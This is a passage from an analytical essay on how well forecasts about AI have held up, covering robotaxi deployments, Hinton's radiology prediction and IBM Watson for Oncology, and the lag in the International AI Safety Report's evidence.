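GM's subsidiary Cruise got further. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In October 2023 another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet because its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. This was exactly the sort of rare event that test driving seldom reveals. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. (Whether spending too early costs more than preparing too late is a question for a later section.)

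Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company served 14 cities by September 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which add up to at least 3,600 cars, about 70 percent of them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

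Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Lyft provided about 16 million a week in 2024. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzes state data showing about 357,000 weekly rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above April's peak. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state that quarter without a passenger. They also still relied on people, stopping for help from remote staff about once every 200 miles.

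Waymo says that over 271 million driverless miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a gap too large to be due to chance. The comparison could still mislead if the human drivers used different roads or reported fewer of their crashes, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, advises some caution about the method. But an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

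The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has now driven nearly the distance the formula requires for a fleet with no deaths, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by late 2025. In both cases, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. If those deaths count, the company would need about 630 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles.

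Self-driving cars still have trouble in rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Six days later, the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions earlier incidents in work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

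Waymo then paused all freeway rides for the second time that year. It had offered them in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company says nobody was hurt, and its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

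Three cars entering the same closure also points to a weakness in per-mile safety statistics, which treat each mile as an independent trial. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average record and still fail repeatedly in a situation its engineers overlooked.

### How wrong the predictions were

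The optimists were right that cars would carry paying passengers without a driver, but their dates were wrong by different amounts, depending on what they had promised. Waymo ran a version of Ford's basic idea, a driverless taxi confined to mapped streets, in Phoenix a year before Ford's deadline, but on a small scale. The service GM promised for 2019 resembles Waymo's of about 2025. The promised million robotaxis is still more than 200 times Waymo's fleet, and no company sells a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

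People who dismissed the technology around 2020 were also wrong if they meant that driverless taxis would remain a demonstration. The missed deadlines gave them good reason to distrust company announcements, but they assumed that several disappointing years would continue, much as Ammann had assumed that several good ones would. A no-change forecast from 2020 would have predicted only one small service in Arizona, and few readers of the gloomy press coverage in 2022, when Argo closed, would have expected half a million rides a week four years later. Those who said only that level 5 was far away have been right so far.

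Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, made a better forecast in March 2016. He said the wait might be three years or thirty, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. A range that wide is unlikely to be wrong, but his reason for it was correct and more informative than a single launch date.

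## Radiology and IBM Watson

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also gave a range of dates in 2016, but a much narrower one than Urmson's. At a conference in Toronto, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. *Is the Singularity Near*, an essay on a website about MRI scanning, quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists "within 5 years", and then that it "might be ten years". Those two dates were late 2021 and late 2026.

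Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected. He found the argument compelling himself, but he separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, whereas the advice also depended on how hospitals work, how many scans doctors would order, and Hinton's claim that there were "plenty of radiologists already".

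Hinton has since revised the claim twice. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). In a June 2026 interview he called it a bad prediction and explained that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans (Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. Asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know.

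Hinton's original statement is hard to score because he set no threshold for "do better". In 2017, a year after he spoke, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. If one such test is enough, his prediction came true early. If he meant that AI would be better across everything radiologists read, nobody had shown that by 2021. In the 2026 interview, he remembered predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, and that version was plainly wrong.

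### Jobs, pay and training places

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | Consultants up 3.9% a year, 2020 to 2025 |
| Unfilled posts or need | 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | 32% fewer consultants than needed in 2025 |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | – |
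| Training | 1,478 places in 2026, up 5% | 11 applicants per place in 2025, against 4 in 2013 |

The American figures on jobs and pay come from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and the figures on training places come from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the National Health Service answered.

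Some of these numbers look more dramatic than they are. The American population grew by about 6 percent over the decade and also aged, so 10 percent more radiologists is a modest rise. American radiologists' pay rose 48 percent in the ten years to 2025, but consumer prices rose by about a third. The British college, which represents radiologists, bases its shortfall figure on the care it thinks patients need, not the jobs that hospitals can pay for, and 38 percent of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025. Still, every indicator of demand moved in the opposite direction to what Hinton's advice implied.

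The exception is applications. The APDR, the association of American radiology program directors, found 15.5 percent fewer applicants for diagnostic radiology than in 2023, though it still expected about 1.6 for each place. A later section covers whether forecasts like Hinton's discouraged applicants, and what harm that did. The shortage of 600 imaging workers around San Francisco, reported in a widely shared headline, is of technologists, who take the images but do not interpret them (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*).

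By September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all the medical AI it had approved, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

### Reading a scan and doing the job

A job consists of many tasks, and software that takes over one leaves the rest. One study followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The figure in the British census is 48 percent. Radiologists spend the rest of their time advising other doctors, preparing for meetings about patients, supervising scans, teaching, and in some cases performing operations.

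This difference matters, but it cannot explain the employment figures by itself. If AI did all the reading, the same number of scans would need only 64 percent as many radiologists on the first estimate, or 52 percent on the second. For employment to recover, the number of scans would have to grow by 56 or 92 percent, which would take about 8 or 11 years at the 5.9 percent annual growth seen in complex scans in England. So something else must have kept AI from doing most of the reading.

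Part of the answer is that the models did worse in practice than in tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Hospitals use different scanners and record cases differently. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which doctors find easiest. One radiologist described a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

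Most models also performed a single task on a single type of image, such as detecting broken ribs on chest scans. A radiologist is responsible for anything that the same scan might show. About 60 percent of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for only a minority of American scans.

Rules also limit the use of software without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, since one fault could harm many patients at once. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, met that standard. It accepts liability, but only when clinics follow strict conditions on the patient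 and the photograph.

People disagree about how much the rules matter. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that the technology is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale. The British evidence supports AuntMinnie's view, at least for the tools in use in 2025. British hospitals are not subject to Medicare's payment rule, and 75 percent of radiology departments use AI. Of those that use it to help interpret images, 13 percent said it had reduced their workload, 15 percent said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. One radiologist complained of having to check the software's stroke findings, often conclude that they were wrong, and then explain this in the report. But the British evidence doesn't fully test Katz's view, because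 a human still reads the scans in Britain too, and much of the possible saving would come from dropping that reading.

Hinton explains his error by saying that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The switch from film to digital images is a good precedent. Radiologists at Vancouver General became 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans within a year of the change. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. It is less clear that AI has had this effect. If AI has hardly reduced the work of reading scans in Britain, it cannot be driving the growth in scans there, which the college attributes to an ageing population, new guidelines and more scanning in emergency departments. Elastic demand probably does not explain why radiologists are busy now,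 though it may protect them when AI does make reading much cheaper.

### Breast screening before and after deep learning

Radiologists had reason to distrust impressive test results, because earlier software had disappointed them. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted it performed 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

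The strongest evidence that newer systems are better comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. From April 2021 to December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

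| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

The result in the last row, published in January 2026, is the most important because a cancer that appears before the next appointment is often one that screening missed, whereas finding more cancers at screening could just mean finding harmless ones. The difference in that row could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test that AI did not make screening worse, and AI passed that test.

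Using AI cut the number of readings by 44 percent with no apparent loss of safety. Software did replace some of the radiologists' labor, which undermines any claim that these tools only work in laboratories. But mammograms are unusually uniform images with one main question to answer, and a radiologist still looked at every one. Most of the reduction also came from dropping the second reader, and in the United States a mammogram normally gets only one reading.

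### What Watson could and could not do

Hinton misjudged what would follow from a capability that did arrive. IBM sold a capability that was largely missing.

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson searched a store of about 200 million pages, produced many possible answers to each clue and scored the evidence for each one. This method suited a quiz, where every clue has a short answer that somebody has already written down. A cancer patient's records, however, are incomplete and full of abbreviations, and specialists may reasonably disagree about the treatment.

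Within days of the broadcast, IBM announced it would take Watson into medicine. In 2013 an executive at WellPoint, an insurer and IBM partner, said Watson diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for doctors. Newspapers repeated the figures, although no published trial supported them. That October the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced it was using Watson in its campaign to end cancer, beginning with leukemia.

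Auditors from the University of Texas System reviewed the MD Anderson project in November 2016. The center had spent $62.1 million, including $39.2 million to IBM under a contract that began at $2.4 million. Doctors had tried the system in pilot tests but were not using it to treat patients, and it did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors also criticized how officials had awarded and paid the contracts. They expressly declined to judge whether the technology worked, so the audit is mainly evidence of bad management, though it is often cited as proof that Watson failed.

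The evidence about capability comes from a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site Stat obtained internal IBM presentations about it. These showed that the system had learned from "synthetic" cases rather than the records of large numbers of patients. The synthetic cases were invented patients, with treatments chosen by one or two specialists for each type of cancer. The system learned from 635 such cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. CheXNet, by comparison, learned from more than 100,000 real X-rays.

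A system trained this way has no information about which patients recovered, so it can at best reproduce the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital. IBM's presentations also described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering replied that this was a test with an imaginary patient. There is no public evidence that the software harmed a real one.

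Studies of Watson for Oncology mostly measured how often it agreed with local doctors. An Indian hospital found 93 percent agreement on breast cancer. A Korean hospital found 49 percent on colon cancer, or 66 percent counting treatments that Watson listed only for consideration. These figures are little help in judging the quality of Watson's advice, since a doctor who already knows what to do gains nothing when Watson recommends the same treatment, and when they disagree, either could be wrong.

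Watson did better at work that was more like the quiz. For about a third of 1,018 patients at the University of North Carolina, a version that searched the literature on cancer genes found possible treatments or trials that a panel of experts had missed. But this version was a search tool, and IBM had promised something much closer to an expert. IBM stopped selling Watson for Oncology around the end of 2020. It had spent about $4 billion on health data companies, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the business to an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

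### Medical AI in 2026

Language models can now do much of what IBM advertised. They read untidy notes, discuss a case in ordinary language and suggest diagnoses, without needing specialists to write fictional cases for each disease. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, run by OpenAI and the clinics' owner, clinicians whose notes a language model checked made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and the study did not show that patients recovered better. But it took place in ordinary clinics with real patients, and IBM had no such evidence in 2013.

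There is still a gap between doing a task and doing a job. Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out important details or missed the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions.

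In radiology, the argument that every finding needs its own model is getting weaker. On a set of 50 difficult cases in 2025, qualified radiologists were right 83 percent of the time, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, 30 percent. Within about two months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51 percent. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the journal *Science* published a paper on a general medical-imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that some systems can already produce a preliminary interpretation, and warns that doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Watson is a poor reason to expect little from medical AI now, because its technology had almost nothing in common with today's.

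The legal obstacles can also change. Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions in early 2026, and the program covers nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. In October the state added a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

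Utah chose low-risk tasks for its pilots. Renewing a drug that a patient already takes is among the safest decisions in medicine, and Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal a mistake that occurs once in several thousand cases, just as the test miles of self-driving cars were too few to reveal rare failures. But the pilots remove the doctor from individual decisions, which American radiology has hardly begun to do.

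Scepticism about rapid replacement therefore has better support than scepticism about capability. But the case against rapid replacement rests partly on rules that a government could change and on demand that may not always grow fast enough. The people most exposed, like Hinton's former student, do little except read scans. In Britain 654 consultants, about a tenth of the total, now work mainly for companies that interpret images remotely. So far even that group has grown, more than doubling in five years.

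## The International AI Safety Report and the delay in consensus drafting

Geoffrey Hinton is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the closest thing governments have to an agreed account of what general-purpose AI can do. His remark on stage about radiologists was his own opinion, but the report is the work of about a hundred people, and AI may have changed by the time they finish describing it.

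### How the report is made

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, the EU and the UN agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's main prize, with Hinton, chairs the report. Bengio (2024) published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, after six months' work. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* give the dates of the later documents.

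| Document | Published | Latest evidence | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | No date in the introduction, but it names a model from May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 5 December 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Test results from August 2025 | – |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | No stated cut-off | – |
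| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | End of November 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers who serve as advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an Expert Advisory Panel whose members are nominated by governments and international organizations. The "over 100 experts" usually mentioned in descriptions of the report include the panel and the advisers. The first full report listed 33 outside organizations as reviewers, and the second listed 48, with OpenAI among the additions.

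The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept. The British government provides much of the secretariat, but Bengio says it agreed that the scientists would be completely independent.

### Reasoning ability in the January 2025 report

In May 2024, the interim report called it contested whether AI systems showed genuine reasoning. It listed "developing entirely novel complex ideas" among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) replaced that item with carrying out long projects independently, such as several days of programming.

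Strong evidence of AI improvement was available for the January report. On GPQA Diamond, a set of especially hard science questions, the best score rose from 33 percent in June 2023 to 70 percent in September 2024, about the level of experts with doctorates. OpenAI's o1 scored 83 percent on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

The report's writers also had evidence that this ability was fragile. Adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems lowered the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5 percent. Two studies also found that failures rose more steeply with problem length than a constant error rate would predict. At a constant error rate of 2 percent per step, a system should fail about 18 percent of ten-step problems and 64 percent of fifty-step ones. Some researchers concluded that the systems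 could not really reason. The International AI Safety Report said that experts disagreed, and that the extent of o1's reasoning ability "remains unclear".

The International AI Safety Report stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024, fifteen days before OpenAI announced o3. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note at the front saying that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had, until shortly before, expected AI to keep failing. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed its risks. He also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform on real work.

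The chapters stayed the same, except for footnotes to several findings that refer readers to the note. This was probably the best fix available, since rewriting the chapters would have required another round of review. But anyone who read only the chapter on current capabilities would have seen o1 described as the state of the art, with only a footnote to indicate that it no longer was.

### Where the time goes

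Some of the delay occurs before drafting begins. Companies share little about their models before release, and independent researchers then need time to test them and publish. The International AI Safety Report accepted some work that had not been peer reviewed because the field moves so fast. But it also counted having "been influential in the scientific community" as one sign of a good source, and new work has had little time to become influential.

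Evidence from studies of people at work is the slowest to arrive. The First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cited experiments in which software developers with AI code-completion tools finished 26 percent more tasks. The first of these experiments began in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so even an update meant to be current partly described the effects of tools that were two or three years old.

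The cut-off gives reviewers a stable text. It came about eight weeks before publication for the first full report and about nine for the second. That time also included editing and layout, so any review after the cut-off delayed publication by at most that long. Earlier review rounds may also have slowed the writing, but the writers could still add new findings during them.

Governments affect the timing of the International AI Safety Report mainly through the calendar of summits, because each edition has come out shortly before one. If an important model appears a month after a summit, the next full edition may be almost a year away. Government clearance explains little of the delay, because the report has no step comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's process, in which member governments approve each summary line by line. Such clearance can delay a report considerably.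 For the panel's 2021 report on the physical climate, scientists stopped taking in new papers at the end of January, and the report appeared in August.

The time spent agreeing on wording is harder to measure. The writers don't need everyone's consent, and the interim report prints differing views in a separate section, which is quicker than resolving them. But a chair who wants experts from rival governments to support the text has good reason to prefer sentences that none of them will object to, and this can weaken the wording even if it causes no delay.

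### How fast the evidence ages

If a capability doubles every *d* months, evidence that is *L* months old understates it by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If the evidence in a report is a year old and METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, current systems have a time horizon about 3.3 times (2^(12/7)) as long as the systems the report describes. If the horizon doubles every four months, the factor is 8 (2³).

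| Age of evidence | Example | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A full edition on the day it comes out | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | The 2026 edition, read in December 2026 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 14 months | The January 2025 edition, just before its successor | 4 | 11 |
| 60 months | A report at the end of a five-year cycle | 380 | 33,000 |

The faster rate fits 2025 better. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The First Key Update gives a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Both comparisons imply a doubling time of about 4.4 months or slightly less.

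The report goes out of date mostly after publication. It is behind by a factor of 1.2 or 1.4 at release, two months after the cut-off, and by a factor of 4 or 11 a year later. Faster review would therefore help much less than more frequent publication.

In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These figures match METR's estimates for 80 percent reliability. Multiplying half an hour by 3.3 or 8 gives an estimate of about 1.6 or 4 hours for December 2026. METR had already reported just over 3 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May, so even the higher estimate may be too low.

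Other statements go out of date much more slowly. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that AI could not yet use robots for useful household work, and that is still largely true. Test scores also change little once they near the maximum. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 75 to 85 percent between December 2024 and October 2025, while the time horizon grew several-fold.

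A reader who treats the figures in the International AI Safety Report as current is in effect forecasting no change in AI after the report's cut-off, often without realizing it. The report itself makes no such forecast. A careful reader can correct for this by looking up the cut-off and applying a recent growth rate, which assumes instead that the trend continued.

### Old evidence and weak wording

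A report can be out of date because of delay or weakly worded because of caution. One way to tell which problem a sentence has is to ask whether the writers would change it if they had today's evidence. They would certainly change "o1 scored 83 percent". They might well keep the January 2025 statement that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", since it is compatible with almost any outcome.

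That statement has no probabilities, so nobody can score it. It also barely changed after another year of evidence. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

In their opinion article four months earlier, Bengio and colleagues wrote more directly that recent advances suggested AI capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". Bengio chairs the report, and Clare and Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition, so the same people used weaker wording in the later document. This is the clearest sign that some of the report's caution comes from its format rather than from ignorance. The evidence is only moderate, because the article does not look as far ahead as 2030 and the writers say elsewhere in the 2026 edition that most experts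 expect AI to keep improving.

Weak wording is sometimes right, because a single confident forecast would misrepresent a group in which half the experts expect a slowdown and half expect an acceleration. But a report can still give numbers when experts disagree, for example the share who hold each view. The 2026 edition moved some way toward this by including forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. Only the forecasts can be scored, because the scenarios have no probabilities.

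A reader who knows the cut-off date can estimate how far a test result has fallen behind, but cannot work out from weak wording which of three possible futures the writers privately thought most likely.

### Slower and faster assessments

Stanford's AI100 study, whose 2016 panel did not foresee general-purpose models, publishes every five years. Its second report came out in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, and was still the current edition when GPT-4 appeared. The factors of 380 and 33,000 in the table show that a five-year cycle cannot keep track of what AI can do, though they should not be taken literally, since no single test covers so wide a range. The cycle is better suited to slower changes, such as how cities or schools adapt.

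The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report drew largely on the institute's own tests of more than 30 models, some of them before release, so it did not have to wait for other researchers to publish. But outsiders can check less of the evidence, because many of the tests concern cyberattacks or biological weapons and remain confidential. The institute also hosts part of the international report's secretariat, so the two projects complement each other more than they compete.

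The OECD took another approach with its AI capability indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025. Experts rate AI on five-level scales for nine human abilities, such as language, vision and problem-solving, and can change a rating without redrafting a chapter. But the OECD took about five years to develop the scales, and the levels are far apart. The most advanced language models were at level 3 for language and could improve a great deal before reaching level 4.

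A newer UN panel on AI is a closer parallel to the safety report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first findings, published on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel covers more subjects than the safety report, including human rights and child safety. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the two reports are not independent.

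### The case for slowness

A report that many governments support is harder to dismiss than a company's announcement. The panel for the January 2025 edition included nominees from both China and the United States. If experts chosen by rivals accept that AI is improving quickly, a minister cannot easily attribute the claim to marketing. This authority is hard to measure, and it depends on who takes part. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries with nominees, including China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

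There is better evidence for the argument that time removes errors. OpenAI's December 2024 results for o3 were a poor guide to the o3 it released in April 2025, which was a different model. The December version scored about 76 percent on the abstract reasoning test that had surprised Bengio, while the released model scored 53 percent at the highest setting that the test's organizers could fully evaluate. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI had announced about 25 percent in December, and Epoch AI measured about 10 percent for the released model, though the test conditions differed. A writer who had rushed the December figures into the main chapters would have had to correct them.

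Contrary evidence about productivity also emerged during the wait. A writer in early 2025 could have cited the experiments in which developers finished 26 percent more tasks. By October, Bengio and colleagues could also cite a trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. Similarly, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, had been public for months before one research group estimated that about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

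These examples support checking individual results but do not justify a yearly cycle. None of the corrections required 30 governments to nominate reviewers, and most came from a few researchers who repeated a test. Bengio's hurried note was also right about the main point. By August 2025 the best models were completing tasks about three times as long as in January, despite o3's weaker scores on release.

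### What the key updates changed

Bengio and colleagues introduced the key updates because, as Bengio put it, the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". By mid-October 2025, the evidence in the January report was more than ten months old, and at a doubling time of 4.4 months it understated the time horizon by a factor of about 5. The most recent results in the first update were about two months old, which reduces the factor to about 1.4. This shorter document still had a panel and senior advisers, so publishing faster did not require abandoning expert review.

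The timing was less helpful. After the January report, readers waited more than eight months for the first update, then received three documents in under four months. The Second Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) dealt with safeguards and risk management, such as methods for making models refuse dangerous requests, and did not update the account of capabilities. A capability update in May 2025 would have helped readers more than one so close to the next full edition.

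Updates also do little to fix weak wording. The first update describes both sides of the debate over whether reasoning models really reason, and notes that rephrasing questions could lower their scores by as much as 65 percent. This is useful to specialists, but it doesn't give officials an estimate of what AI will be able to do in a year.

In January 2025, Bengio and his co-writers identified the lack of a comprehensive, always up-to-date index of AI capabilities, a gap that neither full editions nor occasional updates can fill. A short public table could fill much of it by listing the best result on each important test, its date, and its recent rate of change. Specialists could correct the table every month, and the yearly report could then concentrate on questions that need longer argument, such as how well test results predict performance at work.

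## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In six of the nine cases, the assessors mostly expected too little of AI. In two they expected too much, and in one they were about right.

| Case | Who forecast | What they forecast | Direction of error | Rough size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and JASON, 2016–17 | Officials and scientific advisers | General AI and the reach of deep learning | Too little (too much for cars) | No score until 2036, but two of three warning signs had appeared by 2020 | Capability |
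| National strategies, 2017–18 | Governments and a House of Lords committee | What kind of systems to plan for | Too little | ChatGPT appeared four to five years later | Mostly capability |
| Draft AI Act, 2021 | European Commission | That each system has one intended purpose | Too little | GPT-3 was already 11 months old | Both |
| Surveys since 2016 | AI researchers | Dates for 32 milestones | About right overall | 10 reached by early 2023, about 9 expected | Capability |
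| Benchmark forecasts, 2021–25 | Paid forecasters, later AI enthusiasts | Test scores | Too little, then about right | 38 points in 2022, under 1 point on the closest test in 2025 | Mostly capability |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and specialists | Test scores and an Olympiad gold medal | Too little | They gave the actual results average chances of 10% and 25% | Capability |
| Self-driving cars, 2016–19 | Company leaders and the British government | Launch dates | Too much | About six years for General Motors, longer for others | Deployment |
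| Radiology and Watson | Geoffrey Hinton and IBM | The end of radiologists' work; expert cancer advice | Too much | Radiologists' numbers rose; IBM withdrew its product | Deployment (radiology), capability (Watson) |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | Current abilities and a vague outlook | Too little, mainly through delay | Time horizon 3 to 8 times too short after a year | Capability |

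The sizes are in different units and can't be averaged. Some of the directions are also matters of judgment, because the governments and the safety report made few dated predictions. Their entries describe their assumptions or how quickly their evidence went out of date.

### Capability and deployment

People have both underestimated and overestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and how soon AI would be useful, and the cases include every combination of these errors. The most striking errors fit the common view that people underestimate how fast test scores will rise and expect AI to become useful sooner than it does. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls this view the conventional wisdom.

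| | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | MATH and MMLU in 2022; Olympiad gold | The 2016 survey as a whole; FrontierMath in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified in 2025; folding laundry; Watson |
| **Deployment** | AI companies' revenue in 2025; driverless taxis, among sceptics around 2020 | Slow adoption by European businesses; home robots | Self-driving cars; replacement of radiologists |

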